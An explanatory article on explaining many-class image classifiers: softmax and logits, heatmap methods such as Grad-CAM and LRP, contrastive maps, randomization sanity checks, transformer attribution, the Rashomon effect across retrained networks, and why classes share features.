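# Explaining image classifiers with many classes, and networks that solve the same task differently

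## What an image classifier computes and what an explanation must answer

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a list, such as "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". The accurate ones are mostly deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, often millions of them, come from training on labelled examples rather than from a programmer. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls such networks black boxes in the sense that the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend. People who deploy a classifier, audit it or act on its output still want to know why it gives the labels it gives. The explanation they need depends on what the network computes and on which of several different questions they want answered.

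### From pixels to a label

The network receives an image as numbers and passes them through a series of layers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, while a colour image has three values per pixel. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's output and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. The multipliers are called weights, the units that compute the sums are called neurons, and the results are called activations.

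*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes LeNet-5, a digit-reading network small enough to follow by hand. Its first layer consists of six grids of units called feature maps. Each unit takes a patch of 5 by 5 pixels as input, and all the units in a map share the same 25 weights, so the map responds to one small pattern wherever it occurs in the image. The next layer averages neighbouring values and halves the resolution, because the rough positions of the strokes are usually enough to identify a digit. Later layers combine the maps into larger patterns until 84 numbers remain, and these feed ten output units, one per digit. The network has about 60,000 adjustable parameters. Many later image networks use the same basic design at a larger scale.

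The vector of activations that a layer produces for an image is that layer's representation of the image. Call the representation just before the output h. In the usual modern design two short steps lead from h to a label. The network first computes a raw score for each class k, the logit:

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

Here wₖ is a list of weights belonging to class k, which the network multiplies entry by entry with h and adds up, and bₖ is a constant. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

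pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

K is the number of classes. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit.

The softmax denominator includes every class, so the probability of a class can change even when its own logit does not. Suppose there are three classes, and a photograph gets a logit of 5 for husky, 4 for malamute (a similar sled dog) and 1 for flute. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If an edit to the photograph lowers the malamute logit to 2 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probability of husky rises to 0.94. An explanation of a probability is therefore always partly about the other classes, while an explanation of a logit is about one class alone. The useful quantity for comparing two classes a and b is the difference zₐ − z_b, which equals the logarithm of pₐ/p_b and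 does not depend on any third class.

### What end-to-end training leaves out

LeCun and colleagues describe older recognition systems as a feature extractor, often designed entirely by hand, followed by a general-purpose classifier that learned from examples. A late example is the baseline system that Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) built for *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It first locates the parts of a bird, such as the beak and the belly, and then assigns a species from image features at those locations. When it misclassifies a bird, a person can check whether it located the parts correctly.

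End-to-end training removes the division. All the weights start at random values. The training program runs labelled images through the network and computes a loss, a number measuring how far the output is from the correct label. It then uses back-propagation to calculate how a small change to each weight in every layer would change the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. After enough repetitions, the network labels most images correctly. LeCun and colleagues describe such networks as "synthesizing their own feature extractor".

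The label constrains only the network's final output, and no step between image and label has a name or a prescribed job. A trained bird classifier may have a neuron that responds to beaks, it may spread information about beaks over several hundred neurons, or it may separate the species without using beaks at all. Training doesn't favor any of these over the others if the loss is the same. Anyone who has the weights can compute every activation for any image, but the activations don't come with labels for what they represent.

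### The datasets, and classifiers with an open list of labels

Researchers who study explanations often use the same three image datasets, partly because these differ widely in how many classes they have and how similar those classes are.

MNIST is the smallest dataset. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. Half the images come from Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students. Readers already know what distinguishes a 3 from an 8, so they can judge an explanation at a glance.

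CUB-200-2011 (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah and colleagues note that some pairs of species are nearly indistinguishable even to expert bird watchers. People have marked the location of 15 body parts in each photograph and recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as the colour of the belly. Researchers can compare these annotations with whatever a network appears to use. According to the dataset's official page at Caltech, CUB and ImageNet share images, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the CUB test images.

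The version of ImageNet that most papers use has 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers picked the classes so that none contains another, so 120 breeds of dog are classes but "dog" is not. Every image has exactly one label, even when it shows several things, so a network can be marked wrong for naming an object that is in the picture. The 1,000 classes are a selection from a larger ImageNet of 21,841 categories. The original ImageNet paper had over 76,000 citations by November 2024, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), and a method for explaining image classifiers has had little testing if nobody has tried it on ImageNet.

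In all three cases the list of classes is fixed before training begins, whereas CLIP, a model from OpenAI, lets the user choose the classes after training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network turns images into vectors and the other does the same for texts. Training pushes the two vectors of a true pair to point in similar directions and those of a mismatched pair to point apart. To classify a photograph, the user writes any list of labels and puts each into a sentence such as "A photo of a husky." CLIP measures how closely each sentence's vector lines up with the image's vector, multiplies by a constant, and treats the results as logits for a softmax. The text vectors thus serve as the class weights wₖ. *Interpreting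 CLIP* (2023) describes the classifier as an image encoder followed by a linear classification head, the same form as a network with a fixed list.

With CLIP, the probability of "husky" depends on which alternatives the user entered and on how the classes are worded. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet has one class for the crane that lifts steel and another for the crane that flies, and the text network cannot distinguish the two by class name alone.

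### Four questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, start from the idea that an explanation is an answer to a question. They drew up a bank of questions that users might put to an AI system, and refined it through interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. Three of their categories, Why, Why not and How, carry over directly to image classifiers. This makes four questions once retraining comes into view:

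- Why did this image get this label?
- Why did it get this label and not that other one?
- What does the network use for this class in general?
- Would another, equally accurate network use the same thing?

The most common answer to the plain "why" is a heatmap, also called a saliency or attribution map, which marks how much each region of the image contributed to a score. A heatmap for "husky" might highlight the face and ears. It shows where the evidence is but not how the network uses it. Rudin gives an example in which the maps for two unrelated classes look essentially the same.

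A contrastive explanation answers "why this class and not that one". People often mean this when they ask "why this class", but the two questions can have different answers. Pointed ears and thick fur may raise the husky logit a good deal. If they raise the malamute logit by just as much, they explain why the network's output is a sled dog but not why it is a husky rather than a malamute. The difference between the two logits could come from a small patch of the image that barely shows up in a map for either class.

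The question about a class in general concerns the network's behaviour over thousands of images. Liao and colleagues call explanations of a single prediction local and explanations of the whole model global; an explanation of one class falls between the two. Collecting heatmaps is a poor way to produce one because, as Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) observe in *Summit*, a user would have to compare many single-image explanations by hand to find what they have in common, which becomes tiresome after a handful. Researchers therefore look for concepts. A concept is a direction or pattern in a network's activations, which people interpret by looking at the images that activate it most. If those images all show stripes, and the pattern raises the logit for "zebra", then "the network uses stripes" is a candidate answer for the whole class.

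The question bank doesn't include the question about another network. Its categories, listed in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), cover the input, output, performance and reasoning of the system the user has, along with several kinds of "what if" question about that system. The omission is understandable, since most users never learn that another network was possible. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) asks directly whether two highly accurate models depend on the same internal logic. Bensmail adds that the usual practice is to examine a single trained model and assume that high accuracy goes with one stable way of reasoning.

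An answer to any of these questions can be convincing and wrong. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the network computes, whether or not people find it plausible. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Suppose the model uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, but doesn't use race itself. A rule based on race could then predict the model's output fairly well, but it would be false as an explanation. The same can happen with images when two visible properties tend to occur together, such as a kind of bird and the water behind it.

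### The number of pairs

For a single image, the contrastive question has K − 1 versions, one for each class the classifier did not assign. A full explanation of how the classifier separates each class from every other must cover K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

| Task | Classes | Pairs of classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 45 |
| CUB birds | 200 | 19,900 |
| ImageNet challenge | 1,000 | 499,500 |
| Full ImageNet | 21,841 | 238,503,720 |

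A person can look through 45 explanations in an afternoon. At one minute each, the 499,500 pairs of classes in the ImageNet challenge would take 8,325 hours, or about four years of full-time work. CLIP has no fixed number of pairs, because the user can always type another label.

Most of these pairs, such as husky and flute, are of no interest to anybody. But the 120 dog breeds alone make 7,140 pairs, and a person would want help with many of those. Having many classes makes explanation difficult because the network chooses among all of them at once, and a complete account of that choice is too long for anyone to read. A usable explanation has to omit most of that account, and somebody has to decide what to omit.

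### The number of good networks

The other difficulty, which would remain even with two classes, is that training is partly random. The starting weights and the order of the training images are random, and many recipes also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. A number called the seed fixes all these random choices. Changing only the seed yields a different network, often with nearly the same accuracy.

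Statisticians knew the general problem before deep learning. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories about what happened. Breiman's simplest illustration is a linear formula that uses any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 such combinations, and typically many of them predict almost equally well. Breiman gives three formulas with errors within one per cent of each other. Together they use 14 different variables, and only the eighth appears in more than one formula, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another. Which variables seem to matter therefore depends on the formula chosen. Breiman found the same effect in neural networks. Training a small network 100 times from new starting weights produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal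 test error, each giving a different picture of the data. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, state that the effect occurs in many real datasets.

The Rashomon set contains all models in a given family whose accuracy on a task is within a chosen margin of the best. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) defines it by loss instead, including every model whose loss exceeds the lowest by no more than a tolerance ε.

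Two networks in the set can differ in their predictions. If each is right on 90 per cent of the test images, they may fail on the same images, or on entirely separate ones and so disagree on 20 per cent of the test set. They can also give the same label to the same image on different evidence, which Apicella and colleagues call decision-basis multiplicity. This second difference does not appear in the accuracy figures or even in a list of the predictions, which is part of what researchers mean when they call a training recipe underspecified. A faithful explanation of one network may therefore be false of the network that another seed would have produced, and the test results provide no basis for preferring either network.

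## Explaining one prediction with heatmaps

Heatmap methods differ in what they count as a region's contribution to a class's score, and many have problems when there are several classes to tell apart.

### Three ways to compute a heatmap

The simplest heatmap is the gradient map. Back-propagation, which training uses to adjust the weights, can also continue down to the image, where it gives the effect of each pixel on a logit:

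Mᵢ(c) = ∂z_c / ∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel i, and M(c) is the map for class c. A large entry means a slight change to the pixel would change the logit a lot. This measures the logit's sensitivity to the pixel, which isn't quite the same as the pixel's contribution to the logit. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several refinements. Gradient × input multiplies each entry by the pixel's value. In a linear classifier, these products add up to the logit, apart from the constant. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank baseline to the real photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. Raw gradient maps tend to be speckled, so SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

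Grad-CAM gives a coarser and smoother picture. It was designed for convolutional networks, the family to which LeNet-5 belongs, and it stops at the last layer of feature maps instead of continuing to the pixels. Call those feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on. For a chosen class c, Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight and then adds the maps up:

gₖ = the average over all positions of ∂z_c / ∂Aₖ

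M(c) = max(0, g₁A₁ + g₂A₂ + …)

The second line replaces negative totals with zero (ReLU), so that only evidence for the class remains. The program then enlarges the result, often a grid of about 14 by 14 cells, to the size of the image. In many networks, the output layer receives only the average of each final feature map. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *Finer-CAM* that for these networks gₖ is, up to a constant, the weight on feature map k for class c.

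Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit as a quantity to share out. It starts with the whole logit at the output unit and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share again, until every pixel has a share. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, use this rule for most layers:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / (Σₘ xₘwₘⱼ⁺)

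Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer, xᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the lower layer, and wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight between them if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron with relevance 6 has three inputs, with activations 2, 1 and 3 and weights 1, 4 and −1. The positive products are 2 and 4, so the first input receives 2 units of relevance, the second receives 4 and the third receives none. The first layer needs a slightly different rule because pixel values have a fixed range. Ideally, no relevance is lost between layers, so the map's pixel values add up to the logit.

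### When every class gets the same map

Rudin gives the example of a photograph whose heatmaps for two unrelated classes, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", match. Rudin objects to the custom of demonstrating a method only on the correct class. A reader who sees only the husky map will probably take it as a good explanation, even though a network that is always wrong could produce the same map.

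Gu and colleagues found this behaviour in LRP on three standard ImageNet networks. For each test photograph, they made one map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical. In the clearest case, a photograph contains both a zebra and an elephant, and the LRP maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each highlight both animals.

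This happens because LRP sends relevance back through layers that all classes share, except for the last. For a given image, a neuron with zero activation receives no relevance, whichever class LRP starts from. Pooling layers that keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood also send relevance down the same paths every time. The choice of class changes how LRP first divides the logit, but the relevance then reaches the same pixels in slightly different amounts.

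Grad-CAM has a related problem with similar classes. If two classes have similar output weights, they give similar weights to the feature maps, so their heatmaps must be similar. Zhang and colleagues show this with the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. The Grad-CAM maps for both species cover the blue body. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with less closely related objects. A network assigned a photograph of a screwdriver a probability of 0.49 for "screwdriver" and 0.38 for "syringe", and the two Grad-CAM maps were nearly the same.

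The blue body does raise the grosbeak's logit, so the maps aren't false. But it also raises the grandala's logit, which a map of the grosbeak's logit alone can't show.

### Subtracting the other classes

The natural remedy is to compute maps for the competing classes and subtract them. Gu and colleagues did this for LRP by spreading the zebra's logit evenly over all the other classes, computing an LRP map for this artificial "non-zebra", subtracting it from the zebra map and keeping the positive values. On the zebra and elephant photographs, the new map for each class covers only the right animal. Gu and colleagues concede that the maps for similar classes still look alike. Spreading the logit evenly is probably part of the reason, because the malamute then gets no more weight than the flute in explaining the label "husky".

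Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, weight each competitor by how strong it is. Let t be the target class. The contrastive map is

Cᵢ(t) = Mᵢ(t) − Σ αₛMᵢ(s), summed over all classes s other than t

αₛ = exp(zₛ) / (the sum of exp(zₖ) over all classes k other than t)

The weights αₛ are a softmax over the non-target logits, so they add up to one and the strongest competitors receive most of the weight.

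A photograph might have logits of 5 for husky, 4 for malamute and 0 for flute. When husky is the target, the malamute's weight is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰) = 0.982 and the flute's is 0.018. The ears and the eyes might contribute to the three logits as follows.

| Region | Husky | Malamute | Flute | Plain husky map | Contrastive husky map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| Eyes | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

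The contrastive value is 2.0 − 0.982 × 1.9 = 0.13 for the ears and 1.0 − 0.982 × 0.2 = 0.80 for the eyes. The plain map ranks the ears first, but the contrastive map ranks the eyes first because the ears add almost as much to the malamute logit as to the husky logit.

Computing a separate map for each of 1,000 classes would be slow, but Wang and Wang show that there is no need to. The contrastive map equals, up to scale, the map of the target's probability. The proof takes a few lines. Differentiating the softmax gives

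∂pₜ/∂zₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) and ∂pₜ/∂zₛ = −pₜpₛ

By the chain rule, the map of pₜ is the sum of the maps of all the logits, each multiplied by its derivative:

pₜ(1 − pₜ)Mᵢ(t) − Σ pₜpₛMᵢ(s) = pₜ(1 − pₜ) · [Mᵢ(t) − Σ (pₛ / (1 − pₜ)) Mᵢ(s)]

The fraction pₛ / (1 − pₜ) is the probability of class s as a share of the total probability of all classes except the target. The full softmax denominator cancels, which leaves αₛ. The bracket is therefore the contrastive map, and the factor in front is the same for every region. In the husky example, pₜ is 0.73 and the factor is 0.20, so a map of the probability gives the ears 0.03 and the eyes 0.16, in the same proportion as in the contrastive map.

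A user can get a contrastive explanation by starting back-propagation one step later, at the probability. This works for any method whose maps add up as gradients do. It works for Grad-CAM if the user removes the final ReLU, and the negative regions then show evidence for the competing classes.

Wang and Wang also argue for distrusting plain maps even when they look sensible, because a plain map can change a great deal while the classification it is supposed to explain stays the same. Suppose we edit the last layer so that the ears add 3 more units to the logit of every class. No probability changes, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. But the ears' value in the plain map rises from 2.0 to 5.0, while their contrastive value stays at 0.13.

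Two simpler methods also contrast classes. Mean contrast subtracts the unweighted average of the other classes' maps. Here it gives the ears 1.05 and the eyes 0.90, so the ears still come first. With 999 competitors, the malamute's map would barely affect the average. Max contrast subtracts only the strongest competitor's map. It gives the ears 0.1 and the eyes 0.8, close to the weighted result, but it ignores the third class, which matters when three species are all plausible.

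Plain maps are still useful alongside contrastive ones, because someone who wants to know why the network's answer was a dog at all should care about the ears. Wang and Wang found that maps of the logit locate the object better, while maps of the probability are better at separating classes. They complain that people confuse the two. Image classifiers in PyTorch, a popular programming library, usually output logits, so standard tools often explain the logit even when they use methods designed for the probability.

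### The reproduction on bird photographs

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the original paper's main experiments with their own code. For the test on CUB, they trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network, to recognise the dataset's 200 bird species. They kept only the photographs where the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1, and made a Grad-CAM map for each of the top two species. They then blurred everything except the regions with positive values, or everything except those with negative values, and ran the network again. The score is a class's relative probability, which is its share of the top two classes' combined probability.

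| Class and regions kept | Before blurring | Plain map | Contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up, positive regions | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Runner-up, negative regions | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |
| Top class, positive regions | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top class, negative regions | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |

Keeping the regions that the contrastive map marks as favouring the runner-up made the runner-up the clear winner. The plain map did much worse, most clearly in the second row, where the regions it marks as evidence against the runner-up raised the runner-up's share from 0.288 to 0.402. Blurring alone may push two close classes towards even odds, in which case the plain map's regions add little to that effect. Wang and Wang's original figures for the first row were similar, with the runner-up's share rising from 0.290 to 0.406 for the plain map and to 0.776 for the contrastive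 one.

Eriksson and colleagues also found errors in one of the original paper's equations, for an experiment that nudges pixels in the direction of the map. The paper's stated limit on the size of the nudge was a third of the one Wang and Wang had used. With both corrected, nudging pixels according to the contrastive map still raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy, while using the plain map mainly raised the logit. The reproduced heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, presumably because the original paper doesn't describe how Wang and Wang drew theirs.

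Eriksson and colleagues' most serious objection is to the metric. The contrastive map is the gradient of a probability, and the test measures changes in probability, so they regard a win over the plain map as very much expected. The results confirm that the method does what the derivation predicts, but they are weaker evidence that it beats other contrastive methods, with which Wang and Wang made no large comparison.

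The contrastive map also adds little when no other class comes close to the top one. On photographs where the second class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive regions gave the top class a probability of 0.981 with the plain map and 0.979 with the contrastive one. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that many weak competing classes with similar weights cancel one another out, leaving little to subtract. Yet a confident mistake is one of the cases where a user would most want a contrast. The user can then name the correct class and map the difference between its logit and the predicted class's.

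### Choosing which classes to compare

Finer-CAM, by Zhang and colleagues, takes a similar approach. It applies Grad-CAM to z_c − γz_d, where d is a class similar to c and γ sets the strength of the comparison. By default, γ is 0.6 and the result is averaged over the three most similar classes. With the same γ but only the malamute for comparison, the husky's ears would get 0.86 and its eyes 0.88, which falls between the plain map and the fully contrastive one. The method also works with CLIP, where the user can contrast two text prompts, such as "red epaulets" and "bird", to find the coloured patches on a bird's wings.

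Finer-CAM's measured gains over Grad-CAM are small. Zhang and colleagues masked the top 5 per cent of pixels and measured how much more the target class's probability fell than that of the most similar class. The difference rose from 0.101 with Grad-CAM to 0.112 with Finer-CAM on CUB, and from 0.055 to 0.060 on a dataset of car models.

Photographs with several objects need more care. Xie and colleagues describe one with a cello on the right and a guitar on the left. The network's probabilities were 0.839 for cello, 0.081 for acoustic guitar, 0.036 for banjo, 0.021 for violin and 0.008 for electric guitar. In a contrast with the cello, Wang and Wang's formula would give the acoustic guitar about half the weight and the violin only 13 per cent. But the guitar is a separate object, while "violin" is a competing label for the cello itself.

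Xie and colleagues therefore group classes that the network tends to confuse, based on which labels appear together among its top answers on the training images. Their method first contrasts the groups to locate each object, then contrasts the classes within a group. For the cello photograph, the second step highlights the bottom of the instrument's body as evidence for "cello" and the middle of the strings as evidence for "violin". This is one way to narrow half a million pairs of classes to a handful worth explaining for a given image.

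They also asked students to match a pair of heatmaps to a pair of confusable labels. Postgraduates on a machine learning course got 45 per cent right with separately computed maps, which is no better than guessing, and 83 per cent with the two-step contrastive maps.

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) turns the husky and flute problem into a test that needs no human judges. For each image, the test makes one heatmap for the network's top-ranked class and one for its second, takes the brightest 5 per cent of pixels in each, and measures the overlap. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below one half. Grad-CAM passed on only one of four convolutional networks, DenseNet, and it failed there too when the heatmaps came from the final normalization layer instead of the final convolutional layer.

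Williamson and colleagues' own method, CASE, takes the target class's gradient and removes whatever it shares with the average gradient of the three classes the network most often confuses with the target. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, but two random sets of pixels would also pass comfortably, because they would share only about 5 per cent. The second test, in which they removed the highlighted pixels and measured how far the network's confidence fell, therefore matters as much as the first. CASE was comparable to the other methods on most networks. On VGG, however, removing its pixels lowered confidence by 0.13 on average, against 0.15 for two competing methods, so the pixels that best separate two classes need not be the ones that most support the prediction.

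### Randomization tests

A more basic check is whether a map depends on what the network has learned. If it doesn't, it can't be explaining anything that the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that look for maps that stay the same when they should change. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, and compares its maps with those of a properly trained network.

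Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at every ReLU, produced nearly the same maps from a network with random weights as from a trained one. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had become random, although the signs of the pixel values had changed completely. A person could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

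The tests became popular as a way to rank methods, but Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that they are unsuited to this. Their first argument is that a method that returned random dots would score very well, because the usual measure of similarity between two maps is near its minimum when the maps are unrelated. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain some of their good results.

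Their second point is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomization. The map also shouldn't change much when the output barely changes. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip over layers, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their original values after Binder and colleagues randomized a layer.

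Binder and colleagues summarise other critics, who found that results vary with the task and the network. Integrated gradients passes only if the comparison takes account of signs.

Binder and colleagues accept that a good map should depend on the weights, and their criticism doesn't undermine the strongest negative results. A method whose maps hardly change even when every weight is random is a poor tool for finding out what a network has learned. Passing the randomization tests is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't rule out noise or show that the maps distinguish between classes. Grad-CAM, for example, passes these tests but fails the overlap test of Williamson and colleagues on three out of four networks.

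### Different methods, different maps

Two heatmap methods can mark different regions for the same image, class and network, and the available tests give conflicting results about which to trust. Binder and colleagues compared methods by occlusion, which replaces parts of the image with a blurred copy and checks whether the output changes most where the heatmap is brightest. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients in this comparison, even though it fails the randomization tests.

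How the methods rank also depends on the network. Gu and colleagues covered a small patch of the image at each map's brightest point and measured how far the class's score fell. On VGG-16, the score fell most with guided backpropagation, by 0.448, compared with 0.384 and 0.391 for two versions of contrastive LRP. On AlexNet, an earlier network, the order was reversed, with 0.184 for guided backpropagation and 0.209 and 0.203 for the contrastive versions. Nobody has a correct map to compare against, so a user who tries several methods and keeps the most convincing map is mostly selecting for plausibility.

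Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks for many uses, make the problem worse. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each one by a vector called a token. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of the others. An extra token, the class token, usually feeds the output layer. After several layers, the token for one patch may hold information from anywhere in the image, so its position no longer reliably shows where the evidence came from.

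Grad-CAM needs a grid of feature maps, and a transformer has several possible substitutes for one. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the choices a programmer must make, including the layer, the type of activation within it and the way to average the gradients. These choices allow well over 100 plausible maps for one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier and one standard transformer. Some highlight the dog, some the surroundings, and some look almost inverted. Wall and colleagues also read 175 papers that had used Grad-CAM or a close relative on transformers. Only 26 justified their version or cited work that had adapted the method to transformers, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Readers therefore can't reproduce or judge a transformer heatmap if they are told only that it was made with Grad-CAM.

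Eriksson and colleagues had similar trouble when they applied Grad-CAM to a transformer trained on photographs of food. Most of the maps seemed unrelated to the image, and the good examples came from layers they had picked by hand. They had more success with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information flows from the image patches to the output.

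The basic version of rollout uses no information about the class, as *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) points out, so it would give "husky" and "flute" the same map. A second version multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the chosen logit. With it, Eriksson and colleagues got separate regions for rice and noodles in a single photograph. Using the gradient of the probability instead made the separation sharper when the two classes were about equally likely.

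Newer transformer methods have been partially tested for class discrimination. *DAVE* (2026) compares its maps with those of six other methods in the grid pointing game, which tiles photographs of different classes into one image and measures how much of a class's map falls on the right tile. A method that gave zebras and elephants the same map would fail. The game doesn't test whether a map can separate husky evidence from malamute evidence on the same dog. The overlap test could, but Williamson and colleagues ran it only on convolutional networks. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) examines the different practice of reading classes directly off single patches.

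### Images with more than one sufficient explanation

Even a perfect method would have difficulty with some images, because a heatmap gives each region one number. Suppose a network assigns "husky" a probability of 0.97. Blurring only the face or only the coat lowers the probability to 0.95, because the other region is enough for a confident prediction. Blurring both lowers it to 0.10. If each region is scored by the effect of blurring it alone, both look almost irrelevant. A map that highlights both would suggest that the network needs them together, and a map that highlights only the face would miss the coat. A single heatmap can't show that either region is enough.

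A region is a sufficient explanation if the network gives the same label, with nearly the same confidence, when everything else is hidden. One image can have several such regions. Structured attention graphs display them as a branching diagram. Each branch starts from a small set of patches that is enough for the label and shows how confidence falls as patches are removed one at a time. MULTEX, a software tool, searches for several different sufficient regions using only the classifier's outputs. Both give the user more to read than a heatmap does, but they show when a network can reach the same label from different regions. This helps someone who wants to know whether covering a suspicious region, such as a watermark, would change the label.

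Sufficient regions also differ between networks. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that looks for the pixels a network needs to preserve its output, and applies it to three vision transformers. On ImageNet photographs, all three relied on parts of the object that fit the predicted class, but the highlighted areas were distributed differently in each.

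## Explaining whole classes and pairs of classes with concepts

Concept methods try to identify what the network detected in the region a heatmap marks, which the heatmap alone does not show. These methods can also describe a whole class, because one concept can recur in thousands of images. But classes share many of their features, so a correct description of one class may fit several others equally well.

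### Why classes share features

A small vision transformer ends with a representation h of 384 numbers, from which the output layer computes 1,000 ImageNet logits. The class weights form a matrix with 1,000 rows and 384 columns, so its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most 384. If we know the logits of 384 classes with independent rows, we can calculate h, and from h the other 616 logits. In general, therefore, no edit to a photograph can raise the malamute logit without changing at least one of the other 999.

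*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) shows that this bottleneck makes some rankings of the classes impossible. In the extreme case, a class can never come first. Suppose the malamute's weights and constant are halfway between those of the husky and the Eskimo dog. The malamute's logit is then always the average of the other two, so it never exceeds both. Trained networks rarely contain such a class. Even with a representation of two numbers, any number of classes can come first, because their weight vectors can point in evenly spaced directions around a circle. But the runners-up are then always the top class's neighbours on the circle.

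In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern called neural collapse. They found that if training continues until the loss is close to zero, the representations of a class's training images shrink to nearly a single point. If the classes are equally large, these points are all the same distance apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron, and the class weight vectors line up with them. However, 1,000 classes can only be equally far apart if the representations have at least 999 dimensions.

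*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) works out the ideal arrangements of class vectors when the number of classes is between d + 2 and 2d, where d is the number of dimensions. In these arrangements, no two vectors are less than 90 degrees apart. A theorem by Rankin, which the paper uses in its proof, rules out such an arrangement for more than 2d classes, or 768 when d is 384. Among 1,000 vectors in 384 dimensions, at least two must therefore point partly the same way, so some evidence for one class is also evidence for another.

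*Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes the ideal arrangement of class vectors, for any number of classes, as a softmax code. In a softmax code, the vectors are equally long and placed to maximise the smallest distance between any one vector and the set of weighted averages of the others. The distances between pairs are no longer all equal, so training also has to determine which classes are neighbours. Jiang and colleagues trained a network that represents each image with two numbers on photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs. The four class vectors pointed in different directions, like the main points of a compass, and cat and dog were neighbours in all five runs. Forcing cat and dog to opposite points gave a test accuracy of 89.95 per cent, against 91.90 and 92.13 per cent for the two arrangements that kept them side by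 side.

These results come from networks whose representations and class weights all have length one, and the main test used 100 classes and ten dimensions. Ordinary ImageNet training has no such constraint, and Jiang and colleagues report that the usual alternative, weight decay, doesn't produce evenly spaced classes when there are many of them. They also calculate that the number of dimensions needed for a given separation grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so 384 dimensions are less restrictive than they may seem. A shortage of dimensions can't fully explain why classes share features. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, has 2,048 inputs to its output layer, enough for 1,000 equidistant classes, but explanations of its dog breeds still look alike. Dogs have a lot in common, so a network can use the same nose detector for all 120 breeds.

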